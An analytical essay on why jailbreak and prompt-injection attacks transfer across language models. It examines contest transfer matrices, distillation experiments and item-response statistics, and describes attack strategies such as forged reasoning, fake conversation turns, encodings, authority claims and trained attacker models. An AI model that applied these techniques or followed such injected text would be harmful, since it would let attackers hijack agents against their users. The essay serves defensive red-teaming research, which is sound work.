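Most large language models learn from much of the same web text. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) turns this into an explanation of transfer. Let q(x) be the tendency of a prompt x to elicit a harmful response under the distribution behind the training data, and let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be its tendency to do so in two trained models. If both models approximate the same distribution, then for many prompts

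q(x) ≈ p₁(x) ≈ p₂(x)

and an attack on one model should work on the other. Other prompts exploit an error peculiar to one model, so that p₁(x) is much larger than p₂(x), and these generally do not transfer. The paper puts most attacks found by automated search in this second group, including strings of odd characters optimised against a particular model. Attacks that people write in ordinary language might be more likely to belong to the first. Research on image classifiers offers a precedent. As *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, earlier work found that separately trained classifiers tend to learn similar fragile patterns, so an image altered to fool one can also fool another.

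In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how much the data matter. They started with one-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 data recipes, with three runs per recipe that differed in their random starting values and the order of the data. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in different orders, which produced 150 models. They then ran 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on each model and calculated how closely each pair of models agreed on which prompts worked.

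The correlation was 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models trained on different data. Using the same data therefore added only 0.032, while coming from the same run added another 0.173. Even when models from different runs had identical data and safety training, the same one of 91 attack templates worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs. These results are strong evidence against the idea that common web data determine which attacks transfer.

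The same results offer some support for another kind of shared weakness. A correlation of 0.779 is high for models trained on different data, and the prompts that worked best on one model worked about 92% as often on models from other data recipes. Something other than the recipe must account for that agreement. It could be the safety training or the architecture, which all the models shared, or it could be that some jailbreaks are stronger than others against almost any model. Chang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with different safety data and again found that the pretraining run mattered, but that comparison does not show how closely two models agree when their safety data differ.

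The experiment also does not rule out an effect of web data. A recipe combines a source of text with choices about how to filter and mix it, so two recipes can contain much of the same text. The models were far smaller than those in the competitions, and the prompts were jailbreaks rather than injection attacks. The evidence so far suggests that modest differences in pretraining data have little effect on which attacks work. It does not show what would happen if two developers used completely different text.

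### Distillation and shared representations

The clearest experimental evidence for a shared cause comes from *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), since retitled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. A representation is the internal activity a model produces in response to an input. Angell and colleagues reasoned that if two models represent inputs in similar ways, an attack that exploits a flaw in one model's representations should also work on the other.

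They began by comparing 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. To measure similarity, they gave every model 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly, its nearest neighbours. The similarity of two models is

similarity = (neighbour pairs found in both models) ÷ (neighbour pairs found in either model)

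A score of 0.28 means that the two lists of 100 share about 44 prompts on average. Because the prompts are harmless, the score does not depend on how the models refuse harmful ones.

The researchers also ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times on each model, and an automated judge scored the answers. They measured transfer by how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another. Transfer was high for every pair of highly similar models, but it was also high for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity was not necessary. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

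A correlation like this could have other causes, so the team changed the models' similarity directly, through distillation. They trained a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, using three pairs of models from different families: Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen 2.5 14B. The student never received the teacher's answers to harmful requests. To preserve its safety training, the researchers also trained it on 5,120 of its own refusals.

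Similarity rose in all three pairs. The largest increase was from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in each 100 to about 59. Jailbreaks that worked on the student also became more successful against the teacher, whether they came from the fixed collection or were new attacks that the researchers optimised against the student. A developer who trains on a competitor's harmless answers may therefore produce a model that shares some of the competitor's weaknesses. An attacker could also distil a closed model to get a private copy to practise on.

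The experiment is strong evidence that distillation can increase transfer, but weaker evidence about why. Transfer did not rise in step with similarity, which jumped early in training and then levelled off. The refusals may also have contributed. If they made the student harder to break, the jailbreaks that still worked on it would have been stronger and would succeed more often on any model. Comparing the student only before and after distillation cannot separate the effect of the refusals from the effect of shared representations. Training a second student on the same refusals, but with its own harmless answers in place of the teacher's, would help separate the two.

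Two other studies also fit the idea that models inherit weaknesses from a common source. *ThinkTrap* (2025) examines prompts that make a model generate text almost endlessly and so tie up its operator's computers. Prompts developed on one model also worked on others that had been fine-tuned on the same data from DeepSeek's R1. Sharing an architecture did not have the same effect. *One Leak Away* (2025), which studies models with a common ancestor, used probes of Llama 2 7B Chat's internal representations to predict which jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned version that the probes had not been trained on. Their accuracy was about 75% or more.

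It is unknown how much distillation contributed to transfer in the competitions. That depends on which developers trained on whose outputs, which a transfer matrix does not show. A high transfer rate between two models could just as well result from similar marker formats or similar levels of resistance.

### Different weak points in different families

Different attack strategies work best on different models, which one might not expect if the models had a common flaw. In the later contest, forged reasoning was effective against Claude, GPT and open-weight models. Forged syntax, however, was among the best strategies only for Claude and GPT, while open-weight models were more vulnerable to some strategies that ranked lower overall. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that each family may have its own weak points.

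Tests on individual models show large differences too. *Deep Noir* (2026) reports 1,200 injection trials on each of three models. Attacks that imitate the boundary between parts of the input succeeded 36% of the time on Llama, 14% on Gemma and 6.5% on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. But attacks hidden in encoded text succeeded about 34% of the time on both Gemma and OLMo, and 18.5% on Llama. Russinovich found that gpt-oss-20b obeyed injections more often as the injected text claimed more authority, while Gemma 4 31B obeyed most often when the tone was moderately firm. When the text explicitly claimed to override earlier instructions, one type of attack failed on Gemma all 72 times. Wallace and colleagues trained an automated attacker against nine models at once, and it developed attacks for particular models that often failed on the rest.

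These findings rule out a single flaw that works the same way in every model, but they are compatible with several flaws that overlap between models. An attack transfers if the same text works on both models, even if its strategy is not the best one for both. In the *Deep Noir* trials, Llama and Gemma had different weakest points, yet direct attempts to override instructions succeeded on each of them nearly a third of the time. Korgul and colleagues found that appeals to what other people do, and to consistency with earlier behavior, were the most widely successful forms of persuasion across the six models they tested as web agents. Contest rankings of strategies are a rough guide, because each strategy's average depends on who used it and how well.

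The most defensible version of the view is that many models treat text that an attacker can imitate as authoritative, but their marker formats, training data and individual training runs affect which wording works. This predicts some transfer between most models, and more between models with similar formats or a history of distillation. It does not predict that attacks would transfer better in one direction than in the other, as they did in the competitions. If two models had the same flaw to the same degree, attacks should transfer about equally well in both directions.

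## The view that transfer reflects how strongly each model resists

A simpler explanation for why attacks transfer better from more resistant models to less resistant ones is that attacks vary in strength, models vary in resistance, and an attack tends to succeed when its strength exceeds the model's resistance. An attack that gets past a very resistant model is usually strong, so it will probably get past less resistant models too, whatever flaw it exploits. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* comes close to this view when it suggests that transferability can serve as a proxy for attack strength.

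### One scale for attacks and models

Give each attack a strength s and each model a resistance r. The simplest version of the view is then

P(success) = logistic(s − r) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s − r))

An attack succeeds half the time when its strength equals the model's resistance, 95% of the time when its strength is three units higher, and 5% of the time when it is three units lower. This formula is the Rasch model, from a branch of statistics called item response theory. Exam designers use it to place pupils and questions on one scale.

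LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) describes a game in which players try to make a chatbot say a given bad word. For each round, the leaderboard compares the player's strength with the sum of two other numbers, one for the model and one for the word. A similar formula for the agent competitions would subtract a number for the difficulty of the scenario.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) also gives experimental support for the S-shaped curve. The researchers had AI models write jailbreaks against other models in more than 600 pairings. Success against each target was a logistic function of the gap between the attacker's and the target's scores on a general knowledge test. The researchers fitted a separate curve to each target because safety training differs between developers, and four early Llama models resisted far better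 than their scores predicted. The attackers could also revise their prompts for each target, so the curve describes an attacker's skill rather than the strength of a fixed text.

To see what the formula implies for transfer, suppose people try each of 1,000 attacks once on a robust model A, with resistance 6, and once on a weaker model B, with resistance 3.

| Attacks | Strength | Chance of success on A | Chance of success on B |
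|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 90 | 3 | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 6 | 50% | 95% |

About 11 attacks break A and 97 break B. The ten strongest attacks, 1% of the pool, account for 43% of the successes on A and 10% of those on B. When the organisers replay the successful attacks, those that broke A succeed on B 61% of the time, while those that broke B succeed on A 7% of the time. These results would be the same if every attack exploited the same flaw.

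A transfer matrix can also test the single-scale view. If the view is correct, the target models should rank in the same order in every row. Attacks that broke a robust model should succeed more often on weaker models than when rerun on the robust model (61% against 24% in the example). Two models with equal resistance should have matching rows and columns, even if they come from different developers.

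### How much of the asymmetry is arithmetic

Much of the asymmetry does not even depend on the logistic formula. If people try one common pool of attacks on two models, as Korgul and colleagues did with their fixed set of web-agent attacks, Bayes' rule gives

P(B falls given A fell) × P(A falls) = P(A falls given B fell) × P(B falls)

The lowest and highest success rates in the later contest were 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, the more robust model, and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, 500 of a pool of 100,000 attacks would break Claude and 8,500 would break Gemini. If 60% of the 500 also broke Gemini, 300 attacks would break both. Those 300 are only 3.5% of the 8,500, so the transfer rate would be 60% from Claude to Gemini but 3.5% from Gemini to Claude. Even if all 500 broke Gemini, the rate from Gemini to Claude would be only 5.9%.

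The ratio between the two transfer rates always equals the ratio between the two success rates, here 17 to 1. This holds even if the models fail independently and share no weakness, so the asymmetry alone is not evidence of why attacks transfer. The example is symmetrical relative to each target's ordinary success rate, since an attack that breaks either model is about seven times as likely as usual to break the other.

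The arithmetic also helps explain why the 2025 results looked less extreme. The highest success rate on that contest's leaderboard was 4.4 times the lowest, so a transfer rate of 60% from the strongest model to the weakest would imply about 14% in the other direction.

The competitions only partly meet the assumption of a common pool of attacks. Participants often tried one attack on several models, but they also wrote attacks for particular models, and the organisers replayed only a capped sample of the successful attacks. In the later contest, the asymmetry was larger than the arithmetic predicts. At least 44% of the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 also worked on Qwen3 VL. The success rate of attacks on Qwen3 VL was no higher than the 8.5% for Gemini, so at least 2.6% of the attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, or about seven of 276, should have worked on Opus, but at most one did.

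GPT-5 shows a similar gap. According to Dziemian and colleagues, the more robust models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, and their replies passed the remaining checks in 24% to 46% of those cases. GPT-5's success rate was therefore at most about 1.4%, less than three times that of Opus. At least 44% of the attacks on Opus worked on GPT-5. If transfer reflected how strongly each model resists, about 16% or more of the attacks on GPT-5 should have worked on Opus, but no more than 5% did.

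The sampling could explain some of this excess. With a cap of nine attacks per scenario, Qwen3 VL's 276 attacks must come from at least 31 of the 41 scenarios, including many in which nobody broke Opus. The attacks on Opus come from far fewer scenarios, and those may be easier to attack on every model. Participants may also have tried attacks on Opus that had already worked on other models, which would raise the transfer rates in Opus's row.

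### Are attacks on robust models more fundamental?

The asymmetry also leads Dziemian and colleagues to suggest that attacks on robust models exploit "more fundamental vulnerabilities". They add that attacks on weak models often rely on simpler strategies, and that models at different levels of robustness may fail in qualitatively different ways. This could be true, but the asymmetry is poor evidence for it, because in the example above, attacks on the robust model transferred widely even though the attacks differed only in strength.

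A fair test would compare attacks of equal strength. Researchers could pair attacks that broke Opus with attacks that broke only weaker models, matching them by success rate on a group of mid-range models, and then compare them on models outside that group. If the Opus attacks still succeeded more often, they would have some advantage beyond general strength, but if the difference disappeared, calling them "fundamental" would mean little more than calling them strong.

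### Evidence from item-response models

The strength view is circular if the only sign of an attack's strength is that it succeeded. It can explain transfer only if an attack's strength, measured on some models, predicts its success on others.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted a close relative of the Rasch model to six safety benchmarks, each with results for between 29 and 82 models. The benchmarks consist mostly of harmful requests and multiple-choice questions. Their formula is

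P(safe response) = logistic(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the model's safety, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The estimates of θ ranked the models almost exactly as their plain scores did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. This is weaker support for a single scale than it appears, because both rankings summarise the same responses. They would probably agree even if models differed in several unrelated ways. The researchers themselves caution that a model can withstand direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

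Discrimination also varied widely between prompts. If the same is true of injection attacks, some will work much better on weak models than on strong ones, while others will work about equally well on both. Which of two attacks is stronger could then depend on the target, so no single number could describe an attack's strength.

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They collected responses from 79 models to 2,622 prompts, nearly all jailbreaks, and tried to predict each model's overall attack success rate from its responses to a few prompts. With five prompts, a Rasch model was off by 12.5 percentage points on average. The error fell to 10.8 points when they combined the Rasch model with the plain success rate on those prompts and a map that placed models with similar responses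 close together. The map was more useful with eight dimensions than with one.

The improvement suggests that counting successes and failures misses something about how models differ. But with only five prompts, the full text of the responses was bound to add information. The study is also only an indirect test of transfer, because it predicted overall success rates rather than which attacks would work on which model. Maps built from one category of harmful request predicted success rates in other categories, and maps built from harmless prompts did about as well as those from the typical harmful category. That result favours a single scale, because it points to a general tendency to comply or refuse.

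### Where one scale fails

The clearest counterexample comes from the ChatInject experiments, in which Qwen-3's role markers made injections more successful on Kimi K2 but less successful on Llama 4 Maverick. If models differed only in how strongly they resist, the markers would have changed the success rate in the same direction on both.

The ranking of models can also change with the type of attack. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) collected attacks through a game in which 947 people tried to hijack ten agents. The game assigned each player at random to one of seven models, so differences between players were unlikely to favour any one model. The researchers reran all 10,935 successful attacks on all seven models, kept the 210 with the highest average scores, and ran those five times each on 34 models. The best and worst models stayed much the same when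 the agent had a stronger prompt, but changed with the attack's goal, such as extracting the agent's instructions or triggering a tool. A single scale may therefore describe general resistance fairly well but be a poor guide to a particular application.

The later competition shows signs of the same problem. Across all models, attacks succeeded more often against agents that call tools (4.8%) than against agents that operate a screen (3.1%). The reverse was true for Gemini 2.5 Pro and for Opus 4.5, where attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time with tools and 1.1% with a screen. Only about 60 attacks on Opus succeeded across all settings, so its result may be due to chance.

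The 2025 heat map also departs from a single scale of resistance because its highest rates are on the diagonal, where attacks are replayed on the model they first broke. On a single scale, attacks that broke a robust model should succeed even more often on weaker ones. Participants probably tailored many attacks to the model they first broke, and replaying the source model's own earlier replies may also have raised success rates on that model.

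The evidence for weaknesses specific to one developer's models is mixed. More than 10% of the attacks that broke Claude Sonnet 4.5 also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 1% to 5% of those that broke GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4. In the contest, 1.0% of attacks on Sonnet succeeded, close to the maximum of about 1.4% for GPT-5, so resistance alone may not explain why attacks that broke Sonnet worked on Opus at least twice as often as those that broke GPT-5. A weakness common to Claude models might explain the gap, but no more than 10% of the attacks that broke Claude Haiku 4.5, where the success rate was 1.3%, worked on Opus.

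The low success of GPT and Grok attacks on Opus can fit a single scale of resistance. These attacks worked more than 10% of the time on every other model, including Sonnet. Participants broke Opus half as often as Sonnet, so we would expect roughly a fall from just over 10% on Sonnet to 5% on Opus. A fall to 1% would be harder to explain by resistance alone.

### How both explanations can hold

A single scale already assumes that models have something in common. If each model had entirely separate flaws, an attack's strength against one would say nothing about its strength against another. If instead every model had the same flaw to a different degree, their results would fit a single scale perfectly. The two explanations therefore disagree only about whether the match between a particular attack and a particular model matters as well. A formula that allows for both is

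P(success) = logistic(s − r + m)

where m is positive when the attack suits that model's weak points and negative when it does not.

The jailbreak study by Angell and colleagues supports this combination. A prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another, but the prediction was reliably good only when the two models had similar representations. If a single scale explained transfer, prompts would have the same order of strength on every model, and the prediction would be about equally good for any pair, apart from measurement noise and differences in the models' overall resistance.

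Existing replays could provide a better test for injection attacks. Each attack in the later contest ran on nearly every model, so the replays form a common pool. Researchers could define an attack's sources as the models it broke in the replays, instead of the model a participant first broke with it. Bayes' rule would then hold exactly for any two models that received the same attacks. To find which pairs fail together more often than a single scale predicts, researchers could fit attack strengths, model resistances and scenario difficulties to part of the table of attacks and models, then predict the rest. The single scale would be enough if the errors were random, but if they clustered by developer or by type of attack, the match between attack and model would matter too.

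Such a test needs repeated runs, because the later contest's single replays cannot distinguish an attack that works half the time from one that always works. For an attack that works half the time, the estimated success rate still has a standard error of about 22 percentage points with five runs and 16 with ten. The pool should also include attacks that failed in the contest, since successful attacks alone are a poor guide to how an ordinary attack would do.

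## The view that competitions overstate transfer

The shared-weakness and resistance explanations both assume that the published transfer rates are roughly correct. A sceptic would say that the contests produced much of the transfer. Participants had an incentive to look for texts that work on many models, and the organisers replayed only texts that had succeeded. Every model also faced the same scenarios, without the filters that protect real products. If so, the matrices greatly overstate the chance that an injection that hijacks one company's agent will also hijack another's.

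### Attacks carried from one model to the next

Participants could try a working attack on other models, which Dziemian and colleagues concede "may inflate transferability observations". An attack that broke one model could be counted as an attack from that model even if it had already broken another. Suppose 100 attacks broke model X, and 30 of them had already broken model Y. If 60% of those 30 work again on Y, and 20% of the other 70 do, the measured transfer rate from X to Y is 32%, compared with 20% for attacks developed on X alone. The organisers removed exact duplicates only within each combination of model and scenario, so the same text could be counted for both models.

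People find working attacks sooner on weak models and then try them on strong ones. The successful attacks recorded against strong models therefore include many that already worked on weak ones, which probably exaggerates transfer from strong models to weak ones in particular. The contest limited this a little by showing each participant the models under a different random set of names and selecting the first name on the list by default, so the starting model was effectively random. After a few attempts, though, participants could tell which models were easy to attack.

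Gemini 3 Pro was not in the contest, so nobody could have scored by reusing attacks on it. The 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 worked on Gemini 3 Pro at least 44% of the time, compared with 16% for the whole collection, so double counting does not explain the result. Selection may explain part of it, since an attack that has already worked on several models is probably more general than one written for Opus alone. The Opus row therefore reflects what people find when they try their attacks on many models, as a determined attacker would.

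### A few authors and a small row

The 50 most active of the 464 participants account for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. Four of the five universal templates came from one person each, and those four people wrote 98 of the 117 attacks in the clusters. In the fifth cluster, which covers the fewest scenarios, nine people wrote 19 attacks using much the same text. Most models had a similar number of attackers, but the same few experts could still have supplied most of the successes on every model.

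Concentration does not clearly push transfer rates up or down, but it makes them less certain. One person's attacks tend to succeed or fail together, so ten variants of a text provide less information than ten independent texts. The problem is most serious for the Opus row. If each of its 44 attacks were independent, a transfer rate of 44% would have a standard error of

√(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 44) ≈ 0.075

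and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 59%. (No whole number of successes out of 44 rounds to 44%, so this cell presumably belongs to a model that cannot read images and received fewer attacks. That would widen the interval slightly.)

A standard correction for clustering replaces the number of attacks, n, with an effective number:

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of attacks per author and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of one author's attacks. If 11 people wrote four attacks each and ρ is 0.5, the 44 attacks provide about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval widens to 24% to 66%.

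Even 24% is far above the rate in the other direction. At most one of Qwen3 VL's 276 attacks worked on Opus, which gives an upper limit of about 2%. If clustering made those 276 attacks equivalent to only 55 independent ones, the limit would rise to about 7%. Sampling error therefore cannot explain why attacks transfer so much better from Opus to weaker models than from Qwen3 VL to Opus. It could explain many of the smaller differences within the Opus row, where the rates run from 44% to 81%, because the lowest and highest of 14 noisy estimates tend to be further apart than the lowest and highest true rates.

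### Replaying only successes, and only once

Leaving out failed attacks does not bias a transfer rate, which is calculated only from attacks that broke a source model, but it prevents a useful comparison. If attacks that failed on Opus broke weaker models almost as often as those that succeeded, we would learn little about an attack from its success on Opus.

Running each replay once gives an unbiased average success rate but doesn't show how reliably each attack works. A rate of 44% could mean that 44% of the attacks always work on the target, or that every attack works 44% of the time. An attacker who sent each text five times would succeed at least once with 44% of the texts in the first case and nearly 95% in the second. Many attacks failed when rerun on their own source model, so some attacks must work only some of the time. Single replays therefore understate transfer for an attacker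 who can send the same email repeatedly.

### Shared scenarios and a shared judge

If some scenarios are easy on every model, attacks will seem to transfer even when their wording makes no difference. Suppose that any attack succeeds 20% of the time in half the scenarios and 1% of the time in the other half, whatever the model. If attempts are spread evenly across the scenarios, 10.5% succeed on each model. But an attack that has broken one model has a 19% chance of breaking a second, because it probably came from an easy scenario.

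This problem affects the 2025 collection less, because all its rows cover almost the same scenarios in the same proportions. Easy scenarios therefore cannot explain why attacks on robust models transferred better in that contest. They could still partly explain the later contest's Opus row, which covers fewer than half the scenarios.

An attack can also exploit the judge instead of the model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a scenario in which participants had to make a sales agent knowingly overcharge for insulin. One participant told the agent that the vials were ten times as concentrated as usual, so ten times the price seemed fair, and the automatic judge accepted the sale as a successful attack. A trick like this could work on any model and count as a transfer each time. The organisers used a stricter judge to remove such cases before the replays, but o4-mini,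 itself one of the targets, then judged the replays. The later contest was less vulnerable to such tricks because a program checked the agent's actions in 39 of the 41 scenarios.

### Visible conversations and missing filters

Participants in the later contest could see the conversation, so an attack could refer to a particular email or tool, and the reference still fitted when the organisers changed the model. Products from different companies also differ in their tools and standing instructions, so an attack tailored to one may fail on another for reasons unrelated to the model. A matrix in which only the model varies will therefore tend to overstate transfer between products.

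Switching off the developers' filters has a similar effect. Such protections made a large difference in the LLMail-Inject contest, which Microsoft helped to organise. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 29,000 distinct emails made the assistant call its email tool, and that defences caught all but about 3,000 of them. However, participants could not see the assistant's replies, and the organisers kept the tool's exact name secret.

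The later contest allowed the agent only one turn and required attacks to hide the harmful action. Both rules made attacks harder, which counts against the view that competitions overstate transfer.

### Closed data

Outsiders cannot recompute either competition's transfer matrix. The organisers kept the 2025 attacks for a private leaderboard. From the later contest, they published only the 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that failed on every closed model, and these cannot be used to estimate transfer.

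Gray Swan, which ran the later contest and wrote the report, sells automated red-teaming and so benefits if customers believe that attacks transfer widely between models. Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the contest and commented on its design. The results may still be right despite these interests, which do not all favour the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI hold the full data and could publish an independent analysis.

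### Replaying the LLMail-Inject attacks

Abdelnabi and colleagues released all their data, which made a separate test of transfer possible. The contest used two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Its 461,640 submissions included 2,018 distinct texts that got past the defence and made the assistant send the required message. Russinovich replayed these texts on two models that no participant had attacked, running each text once for every contest level where it had succeeded.

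On gpt-oss-20b, 128 of 2,052 replays (6%) succeeded. Counting replies that hit the length limit as successes would raise the rate to at most 7%. On Qwen3-30B, 117 of 1,537 (7.6%) succeeded. Both rates are well below most rates in the competition matrices, as the sceptic would expect.

But the contest's prompts explain much of the difference. They included warnings not to follow instructions in emails, and in 73% of the failures Russinovich examined on gpt-oss-20b, the model quoted the attacker's request while declining it. When he removed the warnings in a sample of 256 replays, the success rate rose from 7.0% to 25.4%. Participants had also written many of the attacks to get past particular detectors. Encodings and other disguises worked only about 0.4% of the time on the new models, while forged conversation turns and tool calls worked 10% to 30%.

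Russinovich also looked at cases where a team sent the same email to both contest models under the same defence. An email that had worked on one model worked on the other in 44 of 307 cases, or 14%. The rate was 4.5% under one defence and 39% under another. Teams chose which emails to resend, so even this figure may be biased.

The best evidence against the sceptic comes from comparing the two new models. On the 1,537 replays that both received, 105 attacks succeeded on gpt-oss-20b and 117 on Qwen3-30B. If the models failed independently, the expected number of attacks that worked on both would be

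105 × 117 ÷ 1,537 ≈ 8

The actual number of attacks that broke both models was 62. That is 59% of the attacks that broke gpt-oss-20b, whereas Qwen3-30B was broken by 7.6% of all the attacks. Neither model was in the contest, so no participant could have carried a text from one to the other. Easy contest levels may explain some of the overlap, but they could explain all of it only if the successes were concentrated in about an eighth of the replays. An attack's success on one model is therefore strongly correlated with its success on the other, even though most of the attacks broke neither.

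Abdelnabi and colleagues, including Russinovich, report much higher rates from their own replays of LLMail-Inject attacks: 58% on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 32% on Meta's SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. Adapted to new settings, the attacks also worked 37% of the time on a simple coding agent and 28% to 45% of the time on file-management tasks. The targets, the choice of attacks and the surrounding prompts could all contribute to the gap between these figures and Russinovich's 6% to 8%, so no single percentage can describe how well human-written injections transfer.

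### Reusing an attacker instead of a text

Some researchers train a language model to write injections, rewarding it whenever an attack succeeds. Against a new target, this attacker writes a new injection for each task instead of reusing an old one, and it usually gets several attempts. It can therefore succeed against a model that resists all its earlier injections.

Two 2026 papers with several authors in common seem to conflict on how well such attackers transfer to new models. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) states that trained attackers "often generalize poorly to new target LLMs". In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacker on three OpenAI models in turn, from GPT-5-nano to the much more robust GPT-5.6-Terra, then used it without further training on six models it had never attacked. The table gives the share of single attempts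 that succeeded and the share of test cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

| New target model | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD, a defence against injection | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

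Before training, the same attacker almost never succeeded on any of them. The two papers are compatible if the range of models an attacker can hijack depends on which models it practises on. When Yin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-nano with the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the first practice target, success on GPT-5.6-Luna within ten attempts fell from 87.5% to 1.4%, even though the attacker then trained on Luna itself. What it had learned from the weak model hardly worked on the stronger one, so it had almost no successes to learn from. This resembles the poor transfer from weak to strong models in the competitions, although here no participants were reusing texts across models. Success also depended on the type of task: within ten attempts, the attacker trained on GPT-5.6-Terra hijacked GPT-6-Luna in 80% of GitHub tasks, the type it had trained on, but in only 15% of shopping tasks.

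Wang and colleagues built a different kind of attacker, PIMiner, which keeps written notes on strategies that have worked. It adapts its attacks, revising each injection up to ten times in response to the target's behavior. On 21 scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, it hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in 76% and GPT-5.1 in 62%, although it had not practised on either model. It hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 in only one of the 21. The notes also helped other attackers, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 14% to 52%.

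These results give defenders less reason to be reassured by low replay rates, because an attacker whose old texts fail on a new model may still succeed with new ones based on the same ideas. None of the attackers replayed a fixed text, so the results do not confirm the competitions' transfer rates.

### An experiment to settle the size of the effect

Sceptics have good reason to doubt the exact percentages, and even better reason to doubt that they apply to finished products. They have a much weaker case against the claim that models from different developers tend to fail on the same texts, since gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B did so though nobody attacked either in the contest. The finding that attacks transfer poorly from weak models to Opus also holds, because reusing texts across models would tend to raise that rate.

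A better contest would assign each participant at random to one source model, as the game in *Breaking Agent Backbones* did, and keep them from testing on any other. The data would then show which model each attack was developed on. The organisers would replay a random sample of all attempts, including failures, at least ten times on every model. They would report success rates within each scenario and calculate uncertainty by author rather than by attack. A second set of replays, with the developers' filters on and different standing instructions, would measure transfer between products.

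Repeated runs could be affordable. The 2025 transfer experiments cost on the order of $1,000 in model fees, while the contest had a prize pool of $171,800. Random assignment would be harder, because participants who could attack only one model would have fewer chances to win prizes.

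## Whether larger or more capable models resist better

The organisers of both competitions doubt that more capable models resist injection better. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports "limited correlation" between robustness and a model's size, capability or reasoning effort, and Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link with capability. If the organisers are right, attacks won't necessarily transfer less to each new generation, and a company can't rely on upgrading alone to protect its agents. But both contests covered few models, and neither could separate the effect of capability from that of the training developers give their models against injection.

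### Pairs of models in the 2025 contest

After the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, the organisers plotted the average success rate of replayed attacks on each model against the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Attacks tended to succeed less often on models with higher scores. The paper calls this correlation "non-negligible" but gives no coefficient, and it gives the correlation limited weight because some pairs of models do not follow the trend.

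According to the paper, GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o and does better on capability tests, yet attacks in the contest succeeded about equally often on both. o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capability but differ substantially in robustness, with o3-mini among the easiest models to break. The replayed attacks included some that participants had used to break o3-mini but none from o4-mini, which was not in the contest. This cannot explain much of the difference, because attacks from o3-mini made up less than 5% of the collection.

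Exceptions like these show that capability does not guarantee robustness, but more capable models may still tend to resist attacks better. If capability and attack success had a correlation of −0.5 and both followed a normal distribution, the more capable model would be the easier one to break in a third of all pairs.

The organisers also compared attack success with release date and found "little to no correlation". Bazinska and colleagues made the same comparison with b3, the benchmark they built from the attacks in their game, and found that newer models did very slightly better. They caution that they tested few models, all released within a short period.

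### What thirteen models can establish

For the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of r = −0.31 between GPQA Diamond scores and attack success rates across all 13 models. A negative r means that attacks tend to succeed less often on more capable models, and −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The p-value was 0.3, so a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would appear about 30% of the time if there were no link.

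That is not evidence that the link is weak. The standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation is to transform r into a quantity z whose error is roughly normal:

z = arctanh(−0.31) ≈ −0.32

standard error = 1 ÷ √(13 − 3) ≈ 0.32

The 95% interval, calculated by going 1.96 standard errors either side of z and transforming back, runs from −0.74 to +0.29, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, zero or mildly positive. If it were −0.5, a contest with 13 models would have only about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant result. The organisers would need about 80 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.31. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models as independent and seven of the 13 come from three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon).

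Dziemian and colleagues also point to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, which both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond but had attack success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Gemini because Kimi K2 was not tested on the scenarios in which an agent operates a screen, where Gemini did worst. Without those scenarios, Gemini would still have the highest rate in the contest, but by a much smaller margin.

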